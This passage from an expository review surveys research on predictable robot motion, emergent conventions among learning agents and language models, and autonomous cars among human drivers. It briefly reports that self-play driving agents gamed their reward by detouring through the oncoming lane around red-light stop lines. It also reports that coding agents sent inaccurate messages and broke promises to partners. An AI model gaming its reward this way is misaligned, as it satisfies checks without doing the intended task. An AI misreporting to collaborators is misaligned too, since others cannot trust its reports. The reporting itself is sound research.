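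When two agents are about to pass each other, showing which side they will take is usually more useful than showing their destination. A robot driving straight down a corridor is obviously going to the far end, so its path is predictable and its destination is legible, but an oncoming person can't tell which way it will move to let them by. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) reports two studies, each with 45 people, who walked up and down a hallway placing stickers at either end while a wheeled robot drove the other way. People moved more smoothly when the robot signalled its passing side than when it signalled its destination, especially if it could update its choice of side as they approached. They also found the robot more competent and less tiring to deal with. In the second study, legible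 motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings of the robot did not consistently improve.

### A price on surprising the neighbours

Many robots and self-driving cars predict where their neighbours will go, treat those predictions as moving obstacles, and choose the cheapest path around them. This is much faster than planning everybody's movements jointly, but it ignores the fact that the neighbours are making predictions too. Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, proposed that an agent should also run its prediction model on itself, to estimate what the neighbours expect it to do. It then plans as follows:

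1. The agent predicts where every agent, including itself, is likely to be at each of the next several time steps.
2. It generates many candidate plans by randomly varying its current one.
3. It gives each candidate a cost, which is higher if the candidate does the task badly or departs from the agent's own predicted movement.
4. It averages the candidates, giving cheap ones much more weight, carries out the start of the result and begins again.

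The cost of a plan is the sum, over the time steps *k*, of

*J*ₖ + *γ*ᵏ*λ* KL(*q*ₖ ‖ *p*ₖ)

The symbols are:

- *J*ₖ, the ordinary cost of the task at step *k*, such as lost progress or hard braking;
- *q*ₖ, where the plan puts the agent at that step, written as a narrow bell curve around the planned position;
- *p*ₖ, where the prediction model puts it, as a probability distribution;
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly *p*ₖ describes *q*ₖ, which is zero when the two are identical;
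- *λ*, the price of being unpredictable;
- *γ*, a number below 1 that reduces the penalty for later steps, since the neighbours will have updated their predictions by then.

Suppose the prediction for some step is a bell curve with a standard deviation of *σ* metres, and the plan puts the robot *d* metres from its centre. The part of the divergence that the robot can change is then *d*²/(2*σ*²). With *σ* = 1 and a penalty weight of *λ* = 2.5, a departure of half a metre adds a penalty of about 0.3 before discounting, while a departure of 2 metres adds 5. If the prediction is vaguer, with *σ* = 2, the 2-metre departure adds only 1.25. The penalty for a given departure is therefore larger where the model's prediction is firmer. It doesn't depend on whether anybody is nearby, so it can slow a robot down in an empty room, as can the signalling delay proposed for NASA's flying robot.

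Chiva Gil and colleagues derive this cost from the free energy, −*λ* log E[exp(−*S*/*λ*)], where *S* is the cost of the task and E is an average over the predicted movements. The free energy is low when the movements that others predict would also have a low task cost. They rewrite the average in terms of the plan and apply Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, to show that the free energy is never more than the plan's average task cost plus *λ* times the divergence. The planner minimises this upper limit.

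Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, use the same kind of penalty and give the best response for an agent that may choose at random, which is to take each action with a probability proportional to its predicted probability times exp(−cost/*λ*). For example, suppose the neighbours predict a 70% chance that a robot will pass on the left, but the left route costs 3 units more than the right. At *λ* = 1, the robot should go right 90% of the time. At *λ* = 20, it should go left 67% of the time, because matching the prediction now matters more than saving 3 units. The two sides are equally likely at a *λ* of about 3.5.

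The penalty is most useful when the two sides are equally good. The task then gives an agent no reason to prefer either side, so even a slight bias in the prediction determines which one it chooses. If all the agents use the same model, they share the same bias. As they start to move accordingly, the model's predictions become more confident, which increases the penalty for choosing the other side. Chiva Gil and colleagues call this a "soft social convention". It sustains itself much as Lewis's conventions do, but it doesn't forbid the other side, so an agent with a good enough reason can still take it.

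The paper's formula measures how badly the prediction describes the plan, but the paper swaps the two when it explains how to estimate the divergence by sampling. This may be a slip of notation. If the software also swapped them, a prediction split evenly between left and right would pull the robot towards the middle.

### Fewer deadlocks and collisions in simulation

Chiva Gil and colleagues first tested groups of robots in open space. In one task, robots at the corners of a square swapped places with those diagonally opposite, which works best if they all pass on the same side. The researchers ran each of three such tasks 50 times at each setting and measured planning effort, or how much a robot's plan changes from one step to the next. In the symmetrical swap, planning effort fell from 2.12 without the penalty to 0.52 at *λ* = 2.5 and 0.50 at *λ* = 5, so a small penalty was enough to settle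 which side to use. Without the penalty, there were only one or two safety violations per task, and with it there were none.

They then moved to roads in the CommonRoad simulator, with a prediction model that had learned from traffic data. Without the penalty, two cars at a T-junction could both hesitate. The model would then predict more hesitation from each of them, and they would end up waiting for each other. The researchers ran each setting 30 times, with small changes to the starting positions and speeds:

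| | No penalty | *λ* = 2.5 | *λ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction, deadlocks | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| T-junction, mean distance | 30.2 m | 51.2 m | 47.0 m |
| Lane merge, deadlocks | 73.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Lane merge, mean distance | 46.9 m | 75.8 m | 69.9 m |

In the lane merge, the merging car consistently gave way, as human drivers usually do. This behaviour came from the prediction model rather than a programmed rule. Planning effort rose in both road scenarios. Chiva Gil and colleagues attribute the rise to predictions that did not follow the road closely enough and kept pulling the cars off their reference paths. Part of the rise may also reflect that a car stuck in a deadlock has little reason to change its plan.

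The last experiment put one simulated car into four recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of real traffic published by the self-driving company Waymo. The other road users followed their recorded paths. The researchers chose scenes that called for humanlike interaction and ran each one 30 times per setting. The values of *λ* are larger here because the task costs are on a different scale. Each cell gives the share of runs with a collision and the mean distance covered:

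| Scene | No penalty | *λ* = 75 | *λ* = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing 1 | 43.3%; 74.5 m | 0%; 68.4 m | 0%; 55.8 m |
| Crossing 2 | 86.6%; 75.8 m | 0%; 55.4 m | 23.3%; 37.5 m |
| Intersection | 26.6%; 69.7 m | 0%; 72.7 m | 0%; 71.9 m |
| Emergency | 53.3%; 61.4 m | 0%; 68.9 m | 0%; 60.1 m |

At *λ* = 75, the car had no collisions in any scene, and in two of them it also got further. But the value of *λ* mattered a lot at the second crossing, where *λ* = 75 reduced the car's distance by about a quarter, and *λ* = 120 halved it and brought collisions back in 7 of the 30 runs. The paper doesn't explain why they returned. The car may have become so slow that it was in places where the recorded drivers had met nobody, and because their movements were replayed from a recording, they couldn't brake for it.

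These drivers could not respond to the car, so the improvement can't have come from a convention between them and the car. Chiva Gil and colleagues suggest that the penalty improved the car's own predictions. Their model was trained on human traffic, and when the car drove in ways no human would, the model made mistakes such as predicting that another driver would yield when the recorded driver didn't. A car that stays close to its predicted path keeps the model in familiar situations. In the second crossing, the average gap between the car's path and the human driver's fell from 12.7 metres without the penalty to 4.6 at *λ* = 75, which fits this explanation. If so, a single car can benefit even if nobody else uses the method.

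The evidence is still limited. Even for one scene, 30 runs without a collision cannot rule out a true collision rate of up to about 10%, and four selected scenes are not enough to judge traffic in general. Real drivers, unlike replayed ones, would also react to the car, perhaps by yielding or by taking advantage of its caution. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) studies agents that plan around one another, and bases an agent's safety margin on how wrong its predictions were in those encounters. A margin measured on replayed drivers might not hold once drivers can respond.

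### When the observer is wrong

A robot that tries to meet expectations can run into problems if those expectations are wrong. Chiva Gil and colleagues tested this with a single robot that starts midway between two possible goals, A and B. Its actual goal is B, but a simulated observer begins 70% sure that the robot is going to A and updates this belief by Bayes' rule after every movement.

With a moderate *λ*, the robot turns towards B gradually, and the observer's belief follows. With *λ* at 20 or 40, the robot never reaches B. The observer expects it to move towards A, so doing so incurs little penalty, and each such movement makes the observer more confident that A is the goal. If a movement is twice as likely from a robot heading for A as from one heading for B, the observer's belief in A rises from 70% to 82%, and to 90% after a second such movement. Turning towards B would then be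 more surprising than at the start, so it would incur a larger penalty. A robot that optimised legibility would instead correct the observer's mistake early, by moving in a way that points clearly to B.

Chiva Gil and colleagues recommend finding *λ* by trial and error for each planner and prediction model. They also suggest that an agent could adjust *λ* during an encounter, giving predictability more weight when safety is at stake. Liu and colleagues have built a version of this in which robots stay closer to a reference pattern of behaviour in high-risk situations and depart from it more freely elsewhere. They tested it in simulation and on real robots, in tasks that included merging and swapping places. This seems sensible when the reference is right. But if other agents have misread a robot's intentions, penalising unpredictability more as danger rises would make it hardest for the robot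 to correct them when the mistake matters most.

The choice of prediction model matters as much as the penalty for unpredictability. Each agent uses its own model to work out what the others expect, which works only if their models are similar. If two cars from different manufacturers meet at a narrow gap and their models give different predictions about which will go first, both may drive on or both may wait, like the Mexican and British drivers at the narrow bridge.

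A warehouse operator can avoid this by installing the same model on every robot. For public roads, Chiva Gil and colleagues propose that manufacturers develop a shared model as an industry standard. The model would then have something like the force of a traffic law, although people couldn't read its rules as they read a highway code. Manufacturers would also have to install each update at roughly the same time, because an update could change the convention.

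### Learning to be regular

Predictability can also be an aim during training, without any model of what others expect. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns to prefer those that bring more reward. Many algorithms encourage randomness, because it helps the agent explore, and nothing rewards the agent for being easy to follow. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, add such an incentive. Their agent maximises

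expected reward − *k* × entropy rate

where *k* sets the price of being unpredictable. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the agent's next state, given everything it has done so far. A robot that tosses a fair coin at every junction to decide where to turn adds one bit of uncertainty each time. One that always takes the same route adds none.

The entropy rate is awkward to use as a reward because it depends on the agent's whole policy, including how often it acts at random. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore use the uncertainty that remains after the agent has chosen an action, such as whether another car will cut in if the agent tries to overtake. They prove that at least one policy with no randomness minimises this uncertainty, and that any such policy also minimises the true entropy rate. During training, the agent learns to predict what will follow each action and estimates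 this uncertainty from the size of its errors.

On a simulated highway, agents trained this way slowed down and stopped overtaking. Compared with a standard algorithm, the version with *k* = 0.5 drove about 10% slower and earned less reward per time step, but its episodes lasted longer, 29.6 steps on average instead of 24.4, so it earned more in total. At a roundabout, most of the uncertainty was in the roundabout itself, so the agents learned to drive through it at a constant high speed. One agent with a very low entropy rate averaged a reward of 18.0 there, while a less predictable one averaged 29.3, although both varied widely between runs. Predictability should therefore not be treated as a stand-in for safety, since a car can be easy to predict because it never slows down for others.

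A low entropy rate also makes an agent predictable only to someone who has watched it for long enough. Other drivers meet it for the first time and rely on what cars usually do. In a country where people keep right, an agent that keeps left on every empty stretch of road is perfectly regular, but it will surprise oncoming drivers.

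## How learning agents arrive at shared conventions

People often settle on a convention before anyone writes it down, as with many software standards. Learning agents can do the same if each keeps adjusting to the others it meets. A group can agree on a convention fairly easily, but it is harder to ensure that the convention suits the strangers its members will later meet.

### Agreement from chance meetings

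Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, asked how robots could agree on a choice that their designer had not foreseen. In their example, robots have worked in a factory for five years when new parts arrive, which they can attach with either of two widgets. Either works, but two robots that use different widgets do much worse when they have to join their parts. The widgets did not exist when the designer wrote the software, so the designer could not specify which one to use and could only include a general rule for learning from results.

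In their model, two randomly chosen agents meet at each step, and each chooses one of two actions. Both gain a point if they choose the same action and lose a point if they don't. An agent switches when the other action has earned it more in total over the period it remembers. For example, an agent currently playing *a* might remember playing *a* five times and matching twice, for a total of −1, and playing *b* three times and matching twice, for a total of +1, so it switches to *b*. In those eight meetings, five of its partners played *b* and three played *a*. With two actions, the rule always amounts to copying the majority of the partners the agent remembers, although the agent needs to know only its own scores.

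Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that if each agent's memory covers more steps than there are agents, the population will almost certainly agree on one action eventually and never abandon it. They also prove that no rule based only on an agent's own experience can guarantee this in fewer than the order of *n* log *n* meetings, where *n* is the number of agents. Each agent that starts with the losing action must take part in a meeting before it can change. The last few wait a long time because meetings are random and mostly involve agents that have already changed.

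The convergence proof also covers the prisoner's dilemma, where agents end up cooperating because they compare their own past scores instead of calculating a best reply. But in simulations, cooperation took so long to emerge that the rule was useless for most practical purposes, whereas coordination emerged almost as fast as the theoretical limit allows.

Most of the simulations used 100 agents. With full memory, more than 85% of the agents agreed after 800 meetings in 3,010 of 4,000 runs. Unexpectedly, this rose to 3,298 runs when agents erased their memories each time they switched options. Old meetings can mislead an agent because its former partners may have switched since. For *n* agents, a memory of between 2*n* and 3*n* steps was close to optimal, and with 3*n* all the agents agreed within 3*n* log *n* steps, or about 1,400 for 100 agents. Extra options did surprisingly little harm,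 as the number of successful runs halved only when the number of options more than quadrupled.

These agents know nothing about what others expect of them, which supports the criticism that Lewis's definition requires too much understanding. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, found that agents without this understanding can also form conventions in a much richer setting, where they prefer different conventions. Twenty-four agents shared a field of berries in five colours. Each agent earned 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Agents could recolour unripe berries, which ripened faster when more berries had the same colour, so all the agents would do well if they planted a single colour. Each agent had its own neural network and learned by something like habit,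 without planning ahead or knowing the rules. The agents nevertheless established conventions, and even planted colours they liked less when coordination required it.

### Cars that came to use lanes and signals

Researchers train driving agents in simulation because learning to keep right by trial and error on real roads would cause collisions. *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) uses a reward that has no terms for lanes, signals or precedence. A car gains 1 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. It also receives small penalties for jerky control and, to encourage it to arrive quickly, for the distance it still has to travel. Both cars in a collision lose the same amount, whichever caused it.

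Each car has a simulated lidar sensor, which measures the distance to the nearest object along rays in every direction, up to 50 metres away. Pal and colleagues added noise by deleting a share of the rays at random at each step. Each car also receives one of three values from any nearby traffic signal it is facing, without being told which value means stop. After training, the researchers had to watch the cars to work out which value they treated as red.

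At a four-way junction, a car that trained alone ignored the signal. Cars that trained in heavier traffic disobeyed it less often, and so did cars with noisier sensors. A car with accurate sensors can often cross safely on red, but one with noisy sensors cannot reliably tell whether the way is clear.

Lanes followed the same pattern once the cars could choose their paths as well as their speeds. In light traffic, the cars circled the junction as if it were a roundabout. When eight cars trained together, they kept to two lanes on the right-hand side of the road. Cars with 25% or 50% sensor noise followed lanes more consistently than cars with perfect sensors, but at 75% noise, training converged poorly.

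These results suggest that conventions help most when agents have many neighbours or cannot see them well. With few neighbours and a clear view, a car can judge each encounter, and it loses time if it stops at an empty junction. In dense traffic or poor visibility, it has to act on where others are likely to be, and lanes and signals make that easier to guess. A convention would presumably help even more at 75% noise, but the cars failed to learn one. Perhaps a car that misses most of its surroundings can't tell which of its habits prevent collisions. If so, agents may fail to learn a convention where they need it most, and it would be better for a designer to write the rule in advance.

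The learned rules also seem to have allowed an exception for individually safe actions. A law-abiding driver waits at a red light even when the junction is clearly empty, so others can rely on the light. These cars obeyed mainly when they needed to, so to predict what a car would do, an observer would also have to know how much it could see.

Several other habits emerged:

- **Right of way.** At a junction copied from a real one, the car that arrived first also left first about 85% of the time.
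- **Fast lanes.** On a one-way highway, faster cars moved to the right and slower ones to the left, the reverse of the custom in most countries that drive on the right.
- **Signalling.** When each car could send one bit of information to the car behind, the bit revealed more about the sender's heading as sensor noise increased.
- **Following distance.** The cars kept what the paper defines as a safe distance 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for human drivers.

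The last figure is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because the paper's safe distance assumes that the car in front will hold its speed. Under that assumption, two cars both travelling at 20 m/s need no gap. The formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which allows for braking, required about 44 metres.

All the cars in a training run shared one neural network, so what one car learned immediately changed them all. This made agreement much easier than it was for Shoham and Tennenholtz's agents, which each learned separately. This is a form of self-play, in which an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself and so gets no practice with drivers who have learned something else.

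### Left-driving and right-driving groups

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) tested what happens when groups from separate training runs mix. Ten agents moved around a grid of roads, each seeing only its immediate surroundings. An agent gained 1 point for reaching a goal, lost 5 for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. The researchers had to phase in the collision penalty over the first half of training because agents could otherwise get stuck never moving.

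Researchers trained 20 groups of agents to drive. Some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and the agents in every group did well with one another. But when the researchers moved one agent into a group with the opposite convention, it scored lower. More training before the move would not have helped, because the agent already drove well by a rule that its new group didn't follow.

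Their solution was to show the newcomer a few examples of how the existing group behaved. Each example consisted of a situation and the action that one of the group took in it. During self-play, the newcomer then maximised

reward + *λ* × log-likelihood of the observed actions

where *λ* sets the weight on imitating the group. Just 20 examples, 2 from each of the ten agents, were enough to guide it to the right convention. An agent that only imitated the same examples drove badly. Self-play can teach an agent how to steer, avoid others and reach a goal, so the examples only have to show which side to use. This takes far less information than learning to drive.

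A second experiment had many more possible conventions. A speaker knew which of three landmarks a listener should go to and could send one of 20 symbols. Because each landmark could have a different symbol, there were 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible incompatible languages, and agents from separate training runs could not understand each other. A speaker could learn an existing language by imitation alone, because it only had to match three landmarks to three symbols. A listener also had to learn how to move, so it needed self-play as well.

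In a third experiment, two agents could gather plants for 1 point each, or catch a stag for 5 points each if they stepped on it together. Self-play alone never led to joint hunting, because an agent earns little by hunting unless its partner hunts too. When self-play was combined with a moderate number of examples from agents who hunted, the agents often learned to hunt together. Examples can lead an agent to a better convention than it would find by itself.

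The method assumes that the existing group follows a stable convention and that the examples come from that group. Twenty examples are very informative if they come from ten drivers who all keep right, but they might not be if they come from drivers with different habits at an unmarked junction.

### Avoiding choices that a stranger could not guess

A newcomer sometimes has no examples to learn from. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) examines how an agent should train for a partner it will meet only once. In its example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine, but different pairs settle on different levers, so two agents from different pairs match about one time in nine and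 average 0.11 points. They would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one with a different value from the rest.

Their method, other-play, leads agents to this answer by changing the labels during training. Before each game, the program randomly renames the options that are equivalent under the rules, separately for each player. An agent can no longer succeed by always pulling "lever 4", because its partner knows that lever by another name. Formally, the agent maximises its average score with a randomly relabelled version of its partner's policy, whereas ordinary self-play uses the policy unchanged. Hu and colleagues prove that if one player trains this way, the other can do no better than to train this way too.

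They tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give hints about colour or rank, and a perfect score is 25. The five colours are interchangeable, so the program shuffled them. For each method, the researchers trained 12 agents separately and then paired them with one another. Some also had the extra task of predicting whether each of their cards was playable. These are the average scores:

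| Training method | With its training partner | With a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column would not show that anything was wrong. For example, one self-play agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took it to mean "play your second card".

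Hu and colleagues also invited 20 members of a board game club to play with two agents, one trained by other-play and the other by self-play. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. With the same deck of cards, the other-play agent did better in 15 of 20 comparisons, tied in 2 and did worse in 3. The sample is small, but other-play helped with human partners who had not trained with relabelling.

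Other-play works when some option stands out. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that can avoid each other by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Left and right are mirror images, so relabelling removes any reason to prefer one, and slowing down stands out. The two drivers on the unmarked road face the same problem. Suppose they can also pull onto the verge, and a driver who finds the road free scores 1. Without a way to tell left from right, their best strategy is to pull over about 91% of the time, which gives them an average score barely above zero. If both keep right by convention, each scores 1. Other-play can find the safest way to act without a convention, but it can't make the arbitrary choice between left and right that would let both drivers use the road.

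Other-play also works poorly where people have already chosen a convention. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that such methods are meant to avoid specialised conventions and fail to coordinate with partners who use them. A self-driving car in France has to keep right because everyone else does, and it would learn this better from twenty examples of French driving than from any amount of relabelling left and right in training. Other-play also needs someone to specify which options are equivalent. This is easy for card colours, but a real street has signs, slopes and parked cars that make its two sides different.

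### Self-play on the scale of a billion kilometres

Simulators are now fast enough to give driving agents far more practice than any person could get. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produces 42 years of driving experience per hour on a computer with eight graphics processors. The policy was trained without human data, yet it beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks, including recorded scenes with human drivers. The researchers report that it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation.

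This is strong evidence that self-play can produce skilled drivers, but weaker evidence that conventions emerge by themselves, because the designers wrote some of them into the reward. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) count nine individually tuned reward terms in Gigaflow. They note that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

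Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed a similar recipe on a map of Tartu in Estonia and checked which traffic rules their cars learned. The reward included penalties for collisions and for crossing a red light's stop line, and bonuses for staying near the middle of a lane and pointing along it. It had no term for yielding at stop lines or to pedestrians. Their models had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's and drove much less well. On one set of routes in the CARLA simulator, their better-known design, a transformer, scored 29 out of 100 against Gigaflow's 93. Its failures are still informative, because Sisask and colleagues examined them one by one:

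- **Turning lanes.** In 127 of 128 scenarios, a car that started in the wrong lane moved to the correct one before turning.
- **Stop lines.** In 63 scenarios, one car approached on a main road and another from a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop line from the cars changed who gave way in only one scenario.
- **Crosswalks.** Cars stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39% of the time. When the pedestrian was already crossing, 85% yielded, mostly by passing behind, and 15% drove across in front.
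- **Red lights.** Some cars drove around the stop line through the oncoming lane, which avoided the penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed.

The stop-line result is the clearest example of what self-play can leave out. Copies of the same policy can work out who goes first at a junction from their positions and speeds, so they don't need the line. A human driver on the main road relies on it and expects the car on the side road to wait. The cars also had perfect information about everything nearby. This may have made the stop line even less useful, since Pal and colleagues found that cars with clear sight relied less on signals. Sisask and colleagues plan to add hidden objects and sensor errors, which would help test this.

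Cars trained among cooperative copies of themselves may also rely too much on other cars' help. In the CARLA simulator, a car sometimes pulled out to overtake while another was coming towards it. Both braked in time, but then neither moved. The programmers had given the cars different collision penalties during training. Cars with a penalty under a tenth of the maximum were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's penalty made little difference, which suggests that a car with a high penalty has limited ability to compensate for one with a low penalty.

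### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues combined large-scale self-play with the kind of guidance that Lerer and Peysakhovich had used. They first trained a model to imitate a small sample of human driving, then trained a new policy by self-play. The new policy received a reward of 1 for arriving, −1 for crashing or leaving the road, and a penalty for departing from the imitation model. The penalty measures difference in the same way as the soft conventions from a prediction model, but it shapes the policy during training rather than each plan on the road.

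Each policy had about 63 years of simulated experience. The researchers then tested it on 10,000 recorded scenes that it had not seen, with everyone else following their recorded paths:

| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with 10 minutes of human driving | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
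| Self-play with 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Imitation-based training with 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data made little difference to that figure. This again suggests that human examples mainly help an agent choose among ways of driving that it can already learn on its own. But the cars also left the road more than twice as often, so they completed almost the same share of scenes without any failure (96.8% compared with 96.7%). The improvement was in how they dealt with other traffic. The anchored policy tended to wait where the self-play policy drove through narrow gaps. As in the earlier tests on recorded traffic, the other drivers could not react to the car.

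*SPACeR* (2025) instead uses a large model of human driving to reward cars for humanlike behaviour during self-play. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises this approach for the burden of maintaining a separate model. It also criticises an earlier imitation-based method for tying cars to recorded behaviour when self-play could explore beyond it. This second objection has some force for driving skill, since people are not ideal drivers, but less for choices like which side of the road to drive on, where an agent gains nothing by departing from what others do.

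### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models can form conventions in much the same way as Shoham and Tennenholtz's agents. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), agents met in random pairs and each picked a name from a short list. They gained points for picking the same name and lost points for picking different ones. Each agent saw only the results of its own last few meetings, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. Groups of 24 or more agents nevertheless came to agree on a single name.

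The factory robots' rule treated all options alike, but among language models some names won more often than chance would explain, even where an individual agent with no history showed no preference between them. Slight differences in how a model reacts to success or failure with each name could add up over many meetings. The researchers also added agents that always gave an alternative to the established name. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched, so a convention that no one designed can be deliberately manipulated. The number of agents required varied widely between models.

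Picking a name is much simpler than working together on a program. *CooperBench* (2026) tests pairs of coding agents on more than 600 tasks drawn from open-source software. Each agent adds a different feature to the same code, and the two can message each other. The features are compatible, but the agents' changes may clash. On average, the success rate was 30% lower when two agents shared the work than when one agent did both parts. The agents used models from 2025, so newer models may do better.

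The agents often sent vague, inaccurate or badly timed messages, and misunderstood what their partners were doing. Even when they communicated well, they sometimes failed to do what they had promised. Suppose one agent renames a function and updates every use it can see, while the other writes new code that calls it by its old name. Each version works alone, but the combined program fails. A rule against renaming shared functions would prevent this without any messages, although it would also forbid many harmless changes.

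## Autonomous vehicles among human road users

People predict what a car will do partly from the law and partly from what local drivers usually do, and the two can differ. In 2015 the New York Times reported that a Google self-driving car had got stuck at a four-way stop during a 2009 test. The law requires every driver to stop completely, so the car waited for the others to do so. They kept creeping forward instead, and the car never took its turn. It had obeyed the law, but the other drivers seem to have assumed it was letting them go.

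A car can also fit in with human traffic by breaking the law. Feltovich and colleagues described a highway where everyone drives at about ten over the limit. On such a road, other drivers have to brake for or steer around a car that keeps to the limit. Self-play doesn't teach these habits either, because a policy that trains only with copies of itself has no local drivers to learn from. A manufacturer therefore has to decide how far its cars should follow the law where people don't.

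### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some of its cars roll through an all-way stop, a junction where every approach has a stop sign. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold:

- the driver had enabled the feature;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h);
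- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- it had sufficient visibility on the approach;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The feature was part of an "Assertive" driving profile in which, according to SiliconANGLE (2022), the car also changed lanes more often. A human driver still had to supervise.

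Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that there were "no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear and nobody was there. The short stopping distance supports his claim. Even at 5.6 mph, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² stops in less than 2 metres. Tesla also knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims related to the feature after 15 months, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because few cars had the software at first. Claims Journal (2022) reports that only a few thousand cars had it until the end of September 2021, and nearly 60,000 had it by the following January.

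The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, met Tesla twice in January 2022. Tesla then agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles and use a software update to disable the feature that let them roll through stop signs. NHTSA said that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. It added that federal law prohibits unreasonably risky defects, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe", so it didn't matter that the software worked as Tesla intended. NHTSA also told Fierce Electronics that it acts immediately if information shows that a safety risk may exist, so it didn't have to wait for a collision. The feature also appeared to break state laws that require a complete stop.

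Tesla's conditions describe an individually safe action fairly well, but they depend on what the car detects. A cyclist hidden behind a parked van may count on cars stopping at the line, just as a driver coming round a blind bend counts on the lane being empty. The fourth condition, read literally, also leaves out a car stopped at another stop line, whose driver may be about to set off. A full stop protects these people even when the approaching car has not detected them, and everyone can see it and use it to work out whose turn it is.

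On the other hand, many human drivers roll through stop signs too, so a driver following a Tesla might be more surprised by a full stop. NHTSA gave some weight to predictability a year later, when Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with the same driving software, objecting that the cars could cross intersections in an "unlawful or unpredictable manner" (Fortune, 2023). The agency did not have to say what a car should do when obeying the law makes it less predictable.

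### Cars hit from behind

If automated cars stop where people don't expect it, other drivers are likely to hit them from behind more often. Early records seemed to show this. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò et al., 2017) covers crashes involving test vehicles between 2014 and 2017. The most common crash was a conventional car hitting an automated one from behind, and such rear-end crashes were twice as frequent as among conventional cars. Most of the automated cars hit this way were at or near a standstill. But the comparison may be skewed, because companies had to report every scrape, while human drivers often report nothing.

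Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, tried to correct for this. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. They read the companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. They then compared about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways:

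| | Waymo: share of crashes | Humans: share of crashes | Waymo: crashes per million miles | Humans: crashes per million miles | Ratio of rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struck from behind | 20% | 11% | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Struck the car in front | 3% | 11% | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| All crashes | 100% | 100% | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |

The rear-end rows count only crashes between two vehicles. The share of crashes in which the car is hit from behind is about twice as high for Waymo as for human drivers, because Waymo has far fewer crashes of other kinds. Per mile, Waymo's cars seem to be hit from behind less often than human-driven cars, but the estimate rests on 13 crashes and its interval barely includes no difference.

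*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that covers every US operator, looks only at who hit whom, so it needs no mileage figures. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car in front. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Jang points out that if automated cars brake abruptly, this comparison would make them look safer than they are, because abrupt braking would cause more drivers to hit them from behind.

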